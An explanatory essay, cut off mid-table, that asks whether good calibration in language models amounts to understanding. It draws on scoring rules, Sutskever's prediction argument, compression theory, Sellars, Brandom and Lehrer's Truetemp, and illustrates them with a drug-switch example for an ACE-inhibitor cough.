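# Whether good calibration in a language model amounts to understanding

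## What calibration is, and what it would mean to understand

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. People who rely on language models value calibration because it helps them decide when to trust an answer and when to check it. Some researchers also take it as a sign that a model understands its subject, while others think it has nothing to do with understanding.

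Suppose a doctor asks a model which drug should replace lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for a patient who developed a dry cough after starting it. The model answers losartan with 80% confidence. Suppose also that, across thousands of such questions, the answers it gave with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. The doctor can act on that number, but she may still not know why losartan is a good replacement. Lisinopril blocks an enzyme that breaks down a substance called bradykinin, and the leading explanation for the cough is that bradykinin builds up and irritates the airways. Losartan acts at a later step in the same blood pressure pathway and doesn't block the enzyme. A model could be well calibrated on these questions without representing this mechanism internally. It could also describe the mechanism perfectly while reaching its answer some other way.

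In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100. They distinguish "being right" from "knowing you are right". Gemini 2.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its stated certainty matched its accuracy less closely. "Knowing" is a strong word for what they measured, which is whether a model's stated certainty matches how often it is right.

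A doctor may want more than the model's track record. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that she probably consulted the model because the case was unusual. To use its track record, she has to decide which past cases resemble this one, and that depends on what is causing the symptoms, which is what she wants to find out. This seems right about hard cases, though the track record may be all she needs for an ordinary cough caused by a drug.

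### How developers make a language model

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, show, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

For instance, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that this token would have been a little more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The trained model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

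A model with only this training is a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe it in *The Philosophy of Language Models* as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. If it were given the question about the cough, it might well continue with four more exam questions. Developers therefore use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on examples of requests with good responses, then reward it for the kinds of output that human raters prefer. They also reward many recent models for solving problems with checkable answers, and these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that such methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training the predictor.

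A base model's probabilities are forecasts of how a text will continue. Post-training matters for calibration because an assistant's probabilities also reflect which responses were rewarded, and a response can be rewarded for sounding sure.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot understand because it was built to predict tokens and therefore does nothing else. This argument ignores post-training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their objection is reasonable, but the same caution applies to enthusiasts, who cannot infer from the training goal that the model does understand.

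### Measuring calibration

Let p be the confidence a model gives to an answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated when, for every value of p,

Pr(c = 1 | confidence = p) = p

The definition concerns groups of answers. Losartan is either the right choice for this patient or it isn't, so no single answer can show that 80% was the correct number. The definition also depends on which questions go into the group, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model might give 80% confidence on every question in a set, half of them about skin disease and half about preventive medicine, and get 90% of the skin questions right and 70% of the others. It would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set but ten points off in each specialty.

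Researchers usually plot calibration on a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its confidence implied.

Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. To compute it, the researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here is a made-up example with 100 answers.

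| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0.06 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.00 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

Calibration error measures the size of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but not the direction. A model that understates its confidence by ten points on every answer scores 0.10. It therefore doesn't follow, as Boie and colleagues claim, that a model with an error of 0.10 is "confidently wrong" in at least one decision in ten. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a model can look calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, which doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt.

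The Brier score avoids some of this because it is computed on each answer separately and then averaged. Each answer's score is (p − c)², the squared distance between the confidence and the outcome. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honesty is the best policy on average. Say the true chance of being right is q. The expected penalty for stating p is then

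q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, stating 95% gives about 0.18, and stating 60% gives 0.20. The remaining term, q(1 − q), shrinks as the true chance approaches 0 or 1. So a forecaster who can separate likely cases from unlikely ones will have a lower average penalty than one who can't, even if both are calibrated. Forecasters call this ability resolution.

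Log loss is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty for an 80% answer is 0.22 if right and 1.61 if wrong. Unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1 for a single answer, log loss has no upper limit: someone who is 99% confident and wrong gets a penalty of 4.6. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain log loss as surprise, which is zero for an event the forecaster held certain and large for one the forecaster held nearly impossible.

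Log loss is also what next-token training minimizes, with the real next token as the event. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, training pushes a base model toward token probabilities that match the frequencies in text, without a separate objective for calibration. Developers follow log loss closely. OpenAI recently published it for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This improvement in prediction doesn't by itself show better calibration, because log loss also falls when a model that was already calibrated learns to make sharper predictions.

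### Three places to look for a model's confidence

The doctor's 80% could have come from the token probabilities, from repeated sampling or from the model's own statement.

Token probabilities are the most direct source. If the question offers options A to D and losartan is C, a researcher can look at the probability the model gives to the letter C just before it answers. This works because the whole answer is one token. In free text, the probability is split among phrasings. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris", or a full sentence, and the probability of any one string is a poor measure of how strongly the model favors Paris.

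A researcher can measure a model's confidence by sampling many answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. If 16 out of 20 answers recommend losartan, in any wording, the confidence is 80%. The model is semantically calibrated if, across many questions, these shares match how often the most common answer is right. A large share shows only that the model answers consistently, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

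Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, in words or numbers, when someone asks for it. Boie and colleagues used it because anyone can read it without access to the inside of the model. Its meaning depends on when the question is asked. Finlay and colleagues note that confidence given before any reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem at all, while confidence given afterward estimates the chance that the answer it reached through that particular chain of thought is correct. A model could reasonably give 80% before and 40% after if its reasoning had visibly gone wrong.

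The probabilities a model states often differ from its token probabilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that have just read that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Asked for the chance of heads, they correctly say 70%, but the probabilities from which they sample their own coin flips don't match it. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025), token probabilities had better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested, though for GPT-4o the difference was tiny (0.09 against 0.10).

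A claim that a model is calibrated should specify where the confidence came from. The source also matters for judging understanding. A stated confidence is more text, and a model could learn when to write "80%" much as it learns any other phrase. Token probabilities and the share of sampled answers that agree describe how the model behaves, and the model may be unable to report them. Someone who thinks understanding includes awareness of one's own limits will care most about what the model can state, while someone who thinks of it as competence will probably care more about the sampling.

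### Three things people call understanding

Understanding a language lets a reader follow the doctor's question without knowing any pharmacology. Part of that understanding is grammar, and there is good evidence that models have this part. Researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Millière and Buckner conclude from many tests of this kind that modern models are sensitive to abstract sentence structure. Whether models also grasp what the words mean is much more contested.

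Understanding a subject, such as pharmacology or car engines, involves seeing how its parts depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others. This kind of understanding comes in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, it increases with how well a person can use a theory of the subject, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in holding it.

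Understanding why something is so is narrower, and it is the kind that the cough example puts in doubt. A patient might believe that losartan is the right choice "because of bradykinin" simply because a doctor told him. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that accepting a reason on someone's word is not enough for understanding why. A person who understands why can use the connection between the reason and the conclusion to draw new inferences. The patient doesn't know whether another drug from lisinopril's class would help, but someone who understands the reason can see that it probably wouldn't, since it would block the same enzyme.

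These kinds of understanding don't have to occur together, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The philosophy that people bring to the debate also covers some subjects more than others. The Stanford entry, for example, deals mainly with understanding the natural world and other people, and only occasionally with languages and texts. An argument that works for a scientist explaining the tides may need changes before it applies to a system that learned from text.

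Calibration is most relevant to understanding a subject, because a researcher can ask about many parts of the subject and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. It is less relevant to understanding why something happens, because someone can pick the right explanation from a list without understanding it. If a test offered four explanations of the cough and checked whether the model's confidence in the bradykinin explanation was well placed, it would still only be checking confidence against correct answers, and a patient who took the doctor's word for it would also answer correctly.

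### What calibration could have to do with understanding

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², which leaves out air resistance. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%. Two imaginary scientists accept these results but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. One chooses LOOK-UP, on the grounds that performance is at least part of understanding. The other chooses EQUATION, on the grounds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding and EQUATION contains the actual relation between time and distance.

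The same thing can happen with calibration, and people who link it to understanding may be making any of three quite different claims.

One view is that calibration is understanding. In its bare form, this implies that LOOK-UP understands if it prints "83%" beside every prediction, since it is then calibrated on that test, even though it is still a table. It also implies that EQUATION fails to understand if it prints "95%". A more plausible version would also require high resolution over a very wide range of questions, but it would then depend mostly on predictive success in general rather than on calibration.

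A more modest claim is that calibration is evidence of understanding. If calibration is more common among systems that understand than among systems that don't, finding it should raise one's estimate that a system understands. The more often calibration occurs without understanding, the smaller that increase should be. Finlay and colleagues reward models directly for confidence that matches their success, so their models may be calibrated because they were trained to be. This weakens the evidence, much as coaching for a particular exam makes the result a poorer measure of what a student knows. Some evidence remains, since a model still needs some information about its own chances of success to earn the reward.

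The remaining claim, that understanding requires calibration, is hard to believe when applied to human experts. A pharmacologist might be able to explain the cough in full detail and predict the effect of any substitute, yet say she is 99% sure when she is right 85% of the time. Few people would deny that she understands the cough. She lacks a good sense of her own reliability, which may also be a kind of understanding, but of herself. Calibration can still be evidence of understanding without being required for it, just as a cough can be evidence of a drug reaction that doesn't always cause one.

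Four views of understanding lead to different verdicts on the doctor's model. The prediction view, which Queloz and Beckmann trace in part to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, is that a system cannot predict text well enough without understanding the world that produced it, so a good enough record of prediction shows that the model understands. A second view, associated with the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is that understanding requires reasons one can give. On this view, the model is at best like a chicken-sexer who sorts chicks correctly but can't say how, and it does not understand the cough until it can explain it. Deflationists hold that the model works only on the statistics of text, which carry no meaning however accurate they become, so neither its 80% nor its mention of bradykinin shows any understanding. Queloz and Beckmann defend a fourth view, the internal-model view, which Freeborn's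 *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies to machine learning. On this view, the model understands the cough if it contains and uses a representation of how drug, enzyme and airway depend on one another, and calibration and explanation are signs of such a representation.

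## The view that predicting well enough requires understanding

The best-known version of this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The next day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that perhaps the most important improvement in GPT-4 was that it predicted the next word more accurately. He explained why this mattered with the example of a detective novel that has a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the name. Sutskever said that as such predictions improve, "the understanding of the text keeps on increasing" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

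Sutskever reasons that people write what they write because of what they have seen, what they want and what happened to them, so text is "a projection of the world". A predictor can make some progress by learning surface patterns, such as that a name comes next or that the murderer is rarely the first person the police suspect. But he claims that it can only keep improving by learning about the facts and motives behind the words. When people object that this is just statistics, he doesn't quite disagree. "It's not statistics. Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks that to compress the statistics of what people write, a model has to learn what makes them write it.

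Sutskever also gives the example of color. A network trained only on text can still report that red is closer to orange than to blue. He says information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, so a model needs a great deal of text to collect it.

### The detective story in numbers

Suppose the novel has five suspects, and a researcher scores each prediction by log loss, using base-2 logarithms to measure the loss in bits. The loss is one bit if the model gives the true murderer a probability of one half, and two bits if it gives him a quarter.

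Someone who hasn't opened the book gives each suspect 20% and loses −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits, whoever did it. A reader who follows the clues puts 90% on one suspect and 2.5% on each of the other four. Over many such novels, her main suspect is guilty 90% of the time. She loses 0.152 bits when she is right and 5.322 when she is wrong, so her average loss is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 5.322 ≈ 0.67 bits

The first reader and the guesser are both perfectly calibrated. The guesser gives each suspect a 20% chance, and those suspects are guilty 20% of the time because each book has one murderer among five suspects. A researcher who looked only at calibration error would give both a score of zero. A second reader picks the same suspects as the first but is always 99% sure, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other four.

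| | Confidence in main suspect | Share right | Calibration gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 20% | 20% | none | 2.32 bits |
| Careful reader | 90% | 90% | none | 0.67 bits |
| Overconfident reader | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 0.88 bits |

Overconfidence adds 0.21 bits to the second reader's loss, while ignorance adds 1.65 bits to the guesser's. The best form of the prediction view is therefore based on low loss rather than calibration. Good calibration lowers the loss, but the guesser, who knows nothing about the story, is also well calibrated.

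The murderer's name is one word in a long book, so predicting it well barely changes the average loss. If the novel has 100,000 tokens, the reader's advantage of 1.65 bits on the name lowers the average loss per token by less than 0.00002 bits. A model could therefore have an excellent average without ever identifying a murderer. Sutskever could answer that following the plot helps predict many other words, such as what a guilty character says under questioning, and that training keeps finding small reductions in loss after it has found the large ones. That is plausible, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model follows plots should still measure its loss on the name, in novels that were not in its training data.

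### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Bits also measure the length of computer files, and the two measurements match closely enough that any good predictor can serve as a good compressor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain how a method called arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor.

The sender and receiver run the same language model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. She keeps the actual token's share, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "butler" 0.25, the interval left after "the butler" is 0.125 wide. She then sends a binary number that identifies the final interval. The receiver makes the same divisions, sees which share the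 number falls into at each step, and recovers the text exactly.

A narrower interval takes more binary digits to pick out: about three for a width of one eighth. Since the width is the product of all the probabilities, the length of the message is, to within a couple of bits, the total log loss:

length ≈ −log₂ P(first token) − log₂ P(second token | first) − ...

Sending the murderers' names from 1,000 novels would take about 2,320 bits with the guesser's probabilities and about 670 with the careful reader's.

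A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a letter makes the compressed file one bit longer, that letter gets a probability of one half, and if it makes the file three bits longer, it gets one eighth. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and had it fill in the right half of a picture from the left half. The result was much noisier than the language model Chinchilla's, though neither picture was coherent.

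The largest version of Chinchilla shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Although it was trained mainly on text, it also shrank image patches to less than half their size, while PNG, a format made for images, shrank them to 58.5%. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to pick up patterns from the earlier part of a sample.

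### Comprehension as compression

Some mathematicians and computer scientists go further and identify compression with understanding. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, starts from an observation Leibniz made in 1686. Some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones, so finding a law that fits the facts means little unless the law is simpler than the facts. Chaitin makes this precise by treating a theory as a computer program that prints out the facts. A program about as long as the facts can always print them verbatim, but it explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that its program is shorter than the facts. Chaitin writes, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He grants that people understood things before computers existed, but says they couldn't measure how well.

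Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the Chinchilla experiments, brought this idea into AI. He argued that compressing optimally and predicting optimally are equivalent, and he set up a prize, now €500,000, for compressing human knowledge. The theory behind this uses an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It mixes the forecasts of every possible prediction program and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. For any program q, on any text,

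loss of the mixture ≤ loss of q + length of q in bits

If a 1,000-bit program describes how the planets move, the mixture's total prediction loss will exceed that program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the astronomical record becomes. No real computer can run the full mixture, but this bound shows why a short theory that fits the facts is worth finding.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist in this tradition, makes the simpler point that nobody needs to store what they can predict. The full title of his *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) ambitiously extends the principle to beauty, music and jokes.

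Chaitin's measure is stricter than log loss because it counts the length of the program. The weights of the largest Chinchilla model take up about 140 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues found that including them in the compressed file makes a gigabyte of Wikipedia 140 times as long as the original, so the result does not count as a theory of that text by Chaitin's standard. The space saved by compression exceeds the size of the weights only over terabytes of data. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) leave the weights out on the grounds that their size becomes negligible over enough text. This is reasonable for a model that people use on a vast amount of text, but it means that low loss shows only accurate prediction, which is all Sutskever's argument needs, and not the brevity that Chaitin admired.

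Huang and colleagues also have the most direct evidence that lower loss goes with greater ability. They measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to encode web pages, code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They then compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of three areas (knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics), so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. The result is impressive, but they define intelligence as benchmark scores, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that benchmarks measure understanding. Their main results cover only base models, because post-training makes a model less suited to predicting arbitrary text. The doctor's assistant in the cough example is post-trained, so its loss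 on ordinary text is a less direct guide to its ability.

### Understanding as competence and nothing more

Some philosophers would say that Huang and colleagues need no further evidence, because understanding is just the ability to do things. Queloz and Beckmann quote Philipp Koralus, who holds that "what is worth caring about in the notion of understanding" is competence. They also cite Robert Brandom's 2009 remarks about a student trying to understand mathematics. In Brandom's view, the student understands once he has mastered the inferences, so he should practice making the moves instead of waiting for some "inner light" to come on.

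Sutskever argues from good prediction to an underlying grasp of the world that produced the text. The competence view treats understanding as the ability itself, so a skeptic who grants that a model can do everything an expert does has no remaining grounds to doubt that it understands. On this view, every failure also counts directly against understanding. Which ability is in question matters a great deal, because Brandom's student has to draw inferences for himself, which is a different skill from predicting the next words in a textbook.

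In *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview with Patel from November 2025, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are much more like the first. He also said that a fifteen-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply.

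This doesn't retract his 2023 argument, but it suggests that prediction good enough to win contests can still fall short of the understanding he had in mind. A defender of the competence view can reply that the second student has a wider competence, which shows up at work but not in the contest. That seems right, but it also means that a contest score, or the loss on one kind of text, is weak evidence of the competence that deserves to be called understanding.

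### The objection that a model only predicts tokens

A common response to Sutskever is that a language model only predicts the next token, so nothing in it could understand. This is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

Before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one unit inside the network tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The training goal didn't mention opinions, but happy and angry customers write different things, so tracking the customer's mood helps predict the next character. The objection overlooks that this network learned to detect sentiment even though it was trained only to predict characters. Similarly, the reader of the detective novel only writes down a name, but that doesn't mean she didn't follow the plot.

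Millière and Buckner think researchers have to study the trained model, and they describe a more careful skeptic who has done so. This skeptic argues that a model succeeds when a question resembles its training examples and often fails when it doesn't, so a trivial change of wording can ruin its performance. A model that suggests plausible chess moves is less impressive if its training text included thousands of chess games.

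This is a better objection because experiments can test it, and some of the results go against the skeptic. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on sentences in which the verb stands next to its subject still make the verb agree when many words separate the two. The models couldn't have copied the answer from their training sentences. Still, this is evidence about grammar, and a model could pass the test without following a murder plot or knowing why a drug causes a cough.

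### Compression without comprehension

If understanding were simply compression, a program that makes .zip files would understand the medical textbooks it compresses. Queloz and Beckmann discuss this objection along with a case of their own, about the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for two decades. A stenographer could copy his tables in shorthand and fit them into a much thinner book without coming to understand the planets any better. Johannes Kepler did come to understand them better when he compressed the same records into three laws of planetary motion.

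They reply that every compressor exploits some structure, and that it matters which structure it exploits. The .zip program uses repeated strings and differences in how often symbols appear. The stenographer uses repetition in Brahe's notation, so her shorthand would work equally well on tables of invented planets. Kepler's laws compress the tables by describing the orbits, so they can predict where Venus will be next month, which her shorthand can't do. They also apply to planets that Brahe never recorded.

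Experiments by Delétang and colleagues show how much a network can compress text with little knowledge of its subject. They trained a network with only 3.2 million weights on part of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and it compressed the whole gigabyte to 17.0% of its size. A Chinchilla model about 20,000 times larger reached 8.3%. It is hard to believe that the small network understood the articles. When they gave it images, its output was more than twice as long as the original. Its compression of text probably came mostly from learning spelling, common phrases and page formatting. If a large model does understand the articles, that would mostly show up in the further reduction from 17% to 8%, much as the reader's grasp of the plot showed up in a single name.

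But structure in a notation isn't always shallow. In 1913 the logician Henry Sheffer showed that "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives of basic logic can all be defined from a single one, written ↑ and meaning "not both". This was a real discovery about logic, but using only ↑ is inconvenient because it makes sentences longer. "A or B", for example, becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the value of a compression depends on the subject and the purpose. By the same reasoning, a model that has captured English grammar has captured something substantial about English, even if it has learned nothing about medicine.

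In the cough example, a model might give losartan a high probability because "lisinopril", "dry cough" and "losartan" appear together in thousands of texts, or because it represents what the two drugs do in the body. The two kinds of model could have exactly the same loss on standard exam questions, but their predictions would differ for a patient whose cough began a month before she first took lisinopril. The first would still give losartan a high probability because the same words appear, although switching drugs is unlikely to cure a cough that lisinopril didn't cause. The prediction view depends on low loss in cases like hers, which are too rare in ordinary text to affect the average much.

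## The view that understanding requires reasons one can give

The doctor could also ask the model why it recommended losartan. Philosophers who think understanding requires being able to give reasons would care more about the model's answer than about how well it predicts text. Much of their case comes from an argument about knowledge that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars published in 1956.

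### Why a reliable reporter may not know

Suppose a woman says "This is green" whenever she looks at something green in good light, and almost never otherwise. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars asks what more she needs before her words express knowledge. He rejects the view that she needs nothing more, which he calls the "thermometer view", borrowing the label from the philosopher H. H. Price.

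He agrees that her report carries authority, since anyone who hears it can infer that something green is in front of her. But he argues that she must recognize this authority herself, which means knowing that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in normal conditions. To know that, she needs the concepts of green, of her own reports, and of normal conditions.

It follows that nobody can know one fact by looking without knowing others. This seems to start a regress, because a person could learn that her reports are reliable only from earlier observations, which would have required still earlier knowledge. Sellars answers that a child can say "green" at the right moments for years without knowing that anything is green. When she is older, she remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence that her reports are reliable. To call a state knowledge, he writes, is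 to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

A calibrated model has the authority that Sellars describes, because the doctor can infer from its 80% that losartan is probably the right choice. It is harder to say whether the model recognizes that authority. Its stated confidence is a report on its own reliability, which looks like recognition, but a device can give such a report without knowing anything. For example, an engineer could add a second dial to a thermometer that accurately shows the likely error in each reading. Sellars would probably want the model to say what its 80% is based on, such as how it did on similar questions, but a model usually has no record of its past answers.

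Even a model with such a record could give the doctor only a reason to believe that losartan is the right choice, because the model's usually being right doesn't explain the cough. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, similarly distinguishes asking how a student knows that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is a request for the student's evidence, from asking why the Earth orbits the Sun, which is a request for an explanation in terms of gravity. Sellars's argument is about evidence, so it doesn't show on its own that understanding why requires reasons one can give.

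### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom builds on Sellars in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, where he imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It speaks in the same circumstances as a person who knows her colors. Brandom doesn't think this amounts to much, since iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others. Unlike a person, the parrot doesn't treat "red" as implying "colored", as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green". On Brandom's account, a person's practical mastery of these connections is her grasp of what "red" means. The call means nothing to the parrot, though people can still learn something from it, as they can from an instrument.

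Brandom describes claims as moves in a game of giving and asking for reasons. A person who makes a claim commits herself to accepting what follows from it and to defending it if challenged. She is entitled to the claim if her reasons for it are good enough. Richter (2020), in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*, explains the difference between commitment and entitlement with Brandom's examples. Anyone who says that Pedro is a donkey has to accept that Pedro is a mammal, and can't also call him an invertebrate. A sailor who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to predict a storm, but a rising barometer may take that entitlement away. Similarly, a doctor who blames bradykinin for the cough commits herself to the claim that lisinopril affects bradykinin. She is entitled to expect the cough to fade after the switch, unless she learns that the patient has just caught a cold.

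Unlike the parrot, language models easily handle the connection between "scarlet" and "red", but a model trained only on text lacks the parrot's contact with red things. Brandom thinks a speaker must both make inferences and respond to the world. He calls responses without inferences "blind" and inferences without responses "empty". A text-only model would therefore fail his test too, though a model that also takes images at least responds to red things.

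Brandom also retells a story of Sellars's that bears on confidence. John sells ties and can tell green from blue. After his shop gets electric lights, he often calls a blue tie green and notices the mistake only when he takes it outside. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. Brandom thinks John still has the urge to say "green" but declines to endorse the claim because he knows that the lights mislead him. A model that lowers its confidence on a certain kind of question behaves much like John, and its users may benefit just as much. But John can say what is wrong with the lights, while the model might have learned to write "50%" in those cases just as the parrot learned to say "red".

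### Mr Truetemp and the reliabilist reply

The philosopher Keith Lehrer illustrated the same worry with a story about a person, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes from his 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*. A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device senses the temperature and makes him think of the right number. Truetemp is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

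Lehrer's device doesn't produce degrees of confidence, but a better one could. Suppose it detected when its sensor was in direct sunlight, made Truetemp 60% sure of the temperature then and 95% sure otherwise, and was right 60% and 95% of the time respectively. Truetemp would be perfectly calibrated and have some resolution, but he still couldn't give anyone a reason to believe him. If he didn't know the temperature before, it is hard to see how this upgrade would let him know it.

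Reliabilists can answer that he knew all along. On their view, which Alvin Goldman did much to develop, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. For example, a two-year-old can't say why anyone should trust her eyes, but most people would still say she knows that her mother is in the room.

James Beebe, in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (2004), argues that Lehrer's story leaves out too much. Beebe looked at studies of real people who had received new perceptual faculties and found that they normally went through a long and difficult adaptation. For Truetemp's device to work as described, its designers would have had to supply all the reorganized brain circuitry and cognitive skills that those people acquired. Beebe finds that readers who realize this no longer think Truetemp's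 beliefs are unjustified.

Other philosophers keep the emphasis on reliability but agree with Lehrer about Truetemp. One proposal is that knowledge must come from a skill. Ernest Sosa's example is an archer, who becomes reliable through practice and instruction, whereas Truetemp has never practiced anything. John Greco and Daniel Breyer instead hold that Truetemp doesn't own his beliefs in the way justification requires. Bayer (2014), in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, calls this defense an "unlucky gambit".

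Language models fare better than Truetemp under the proposal about skill. A model's answers and token probabilities came out of the same long training, in which an algorithm corrected it at every token. That is at least closer to the archer's practice than to the surgery that gave Truetemp a finished device, although the model didn't attend to a teacher.

But all of this concerns whether Truetemp knows the temperature. A reliabilist doesn't have to say that he understands why it is 104 degrees, and he presumably doesn't, since he gets no information about the weather from the device. Similarly, even if the reliabilist is right that the model knows losartan is the better drug, the model might not understand the cough.

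### Hills's abilities applied to the cough

Alison Hills's account is more useful for judging understanding because her 2016 article *Understanding Why* lists six abilities that a person has when they understand why something is true. The table applies them to the model that answered "losartan" with 80% confidence.

| Ability | A question that would test it | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | You have just read that lisinopril blocks the enzyme that breaks down bradykinin. What should happen to the cough if the enzyme starts working again? | It should fade as the bradykinin clears |
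| Explain in one's own words | How would you put this to a patient who knows no biology? | The old pill let an irritating substance build up, and the new one doesn't |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Drug A blocks an enzyme that clears an airway irritant, and drug B doesn't. Which is likelier to cause a cough? | Drug A |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Aliskiren acts earlier in the same pathway and doesn't block the enzyme. Is it likely to cause this cough? | No |
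| Give the reason for the conclusion | Why does losartan seldom cause this cough? | It leaves the enzyme free to break down bradykinin |
| Give the reason for a similar conclusion | Enalapril often causes the cough too. Why? | It blocks the same enzyme |

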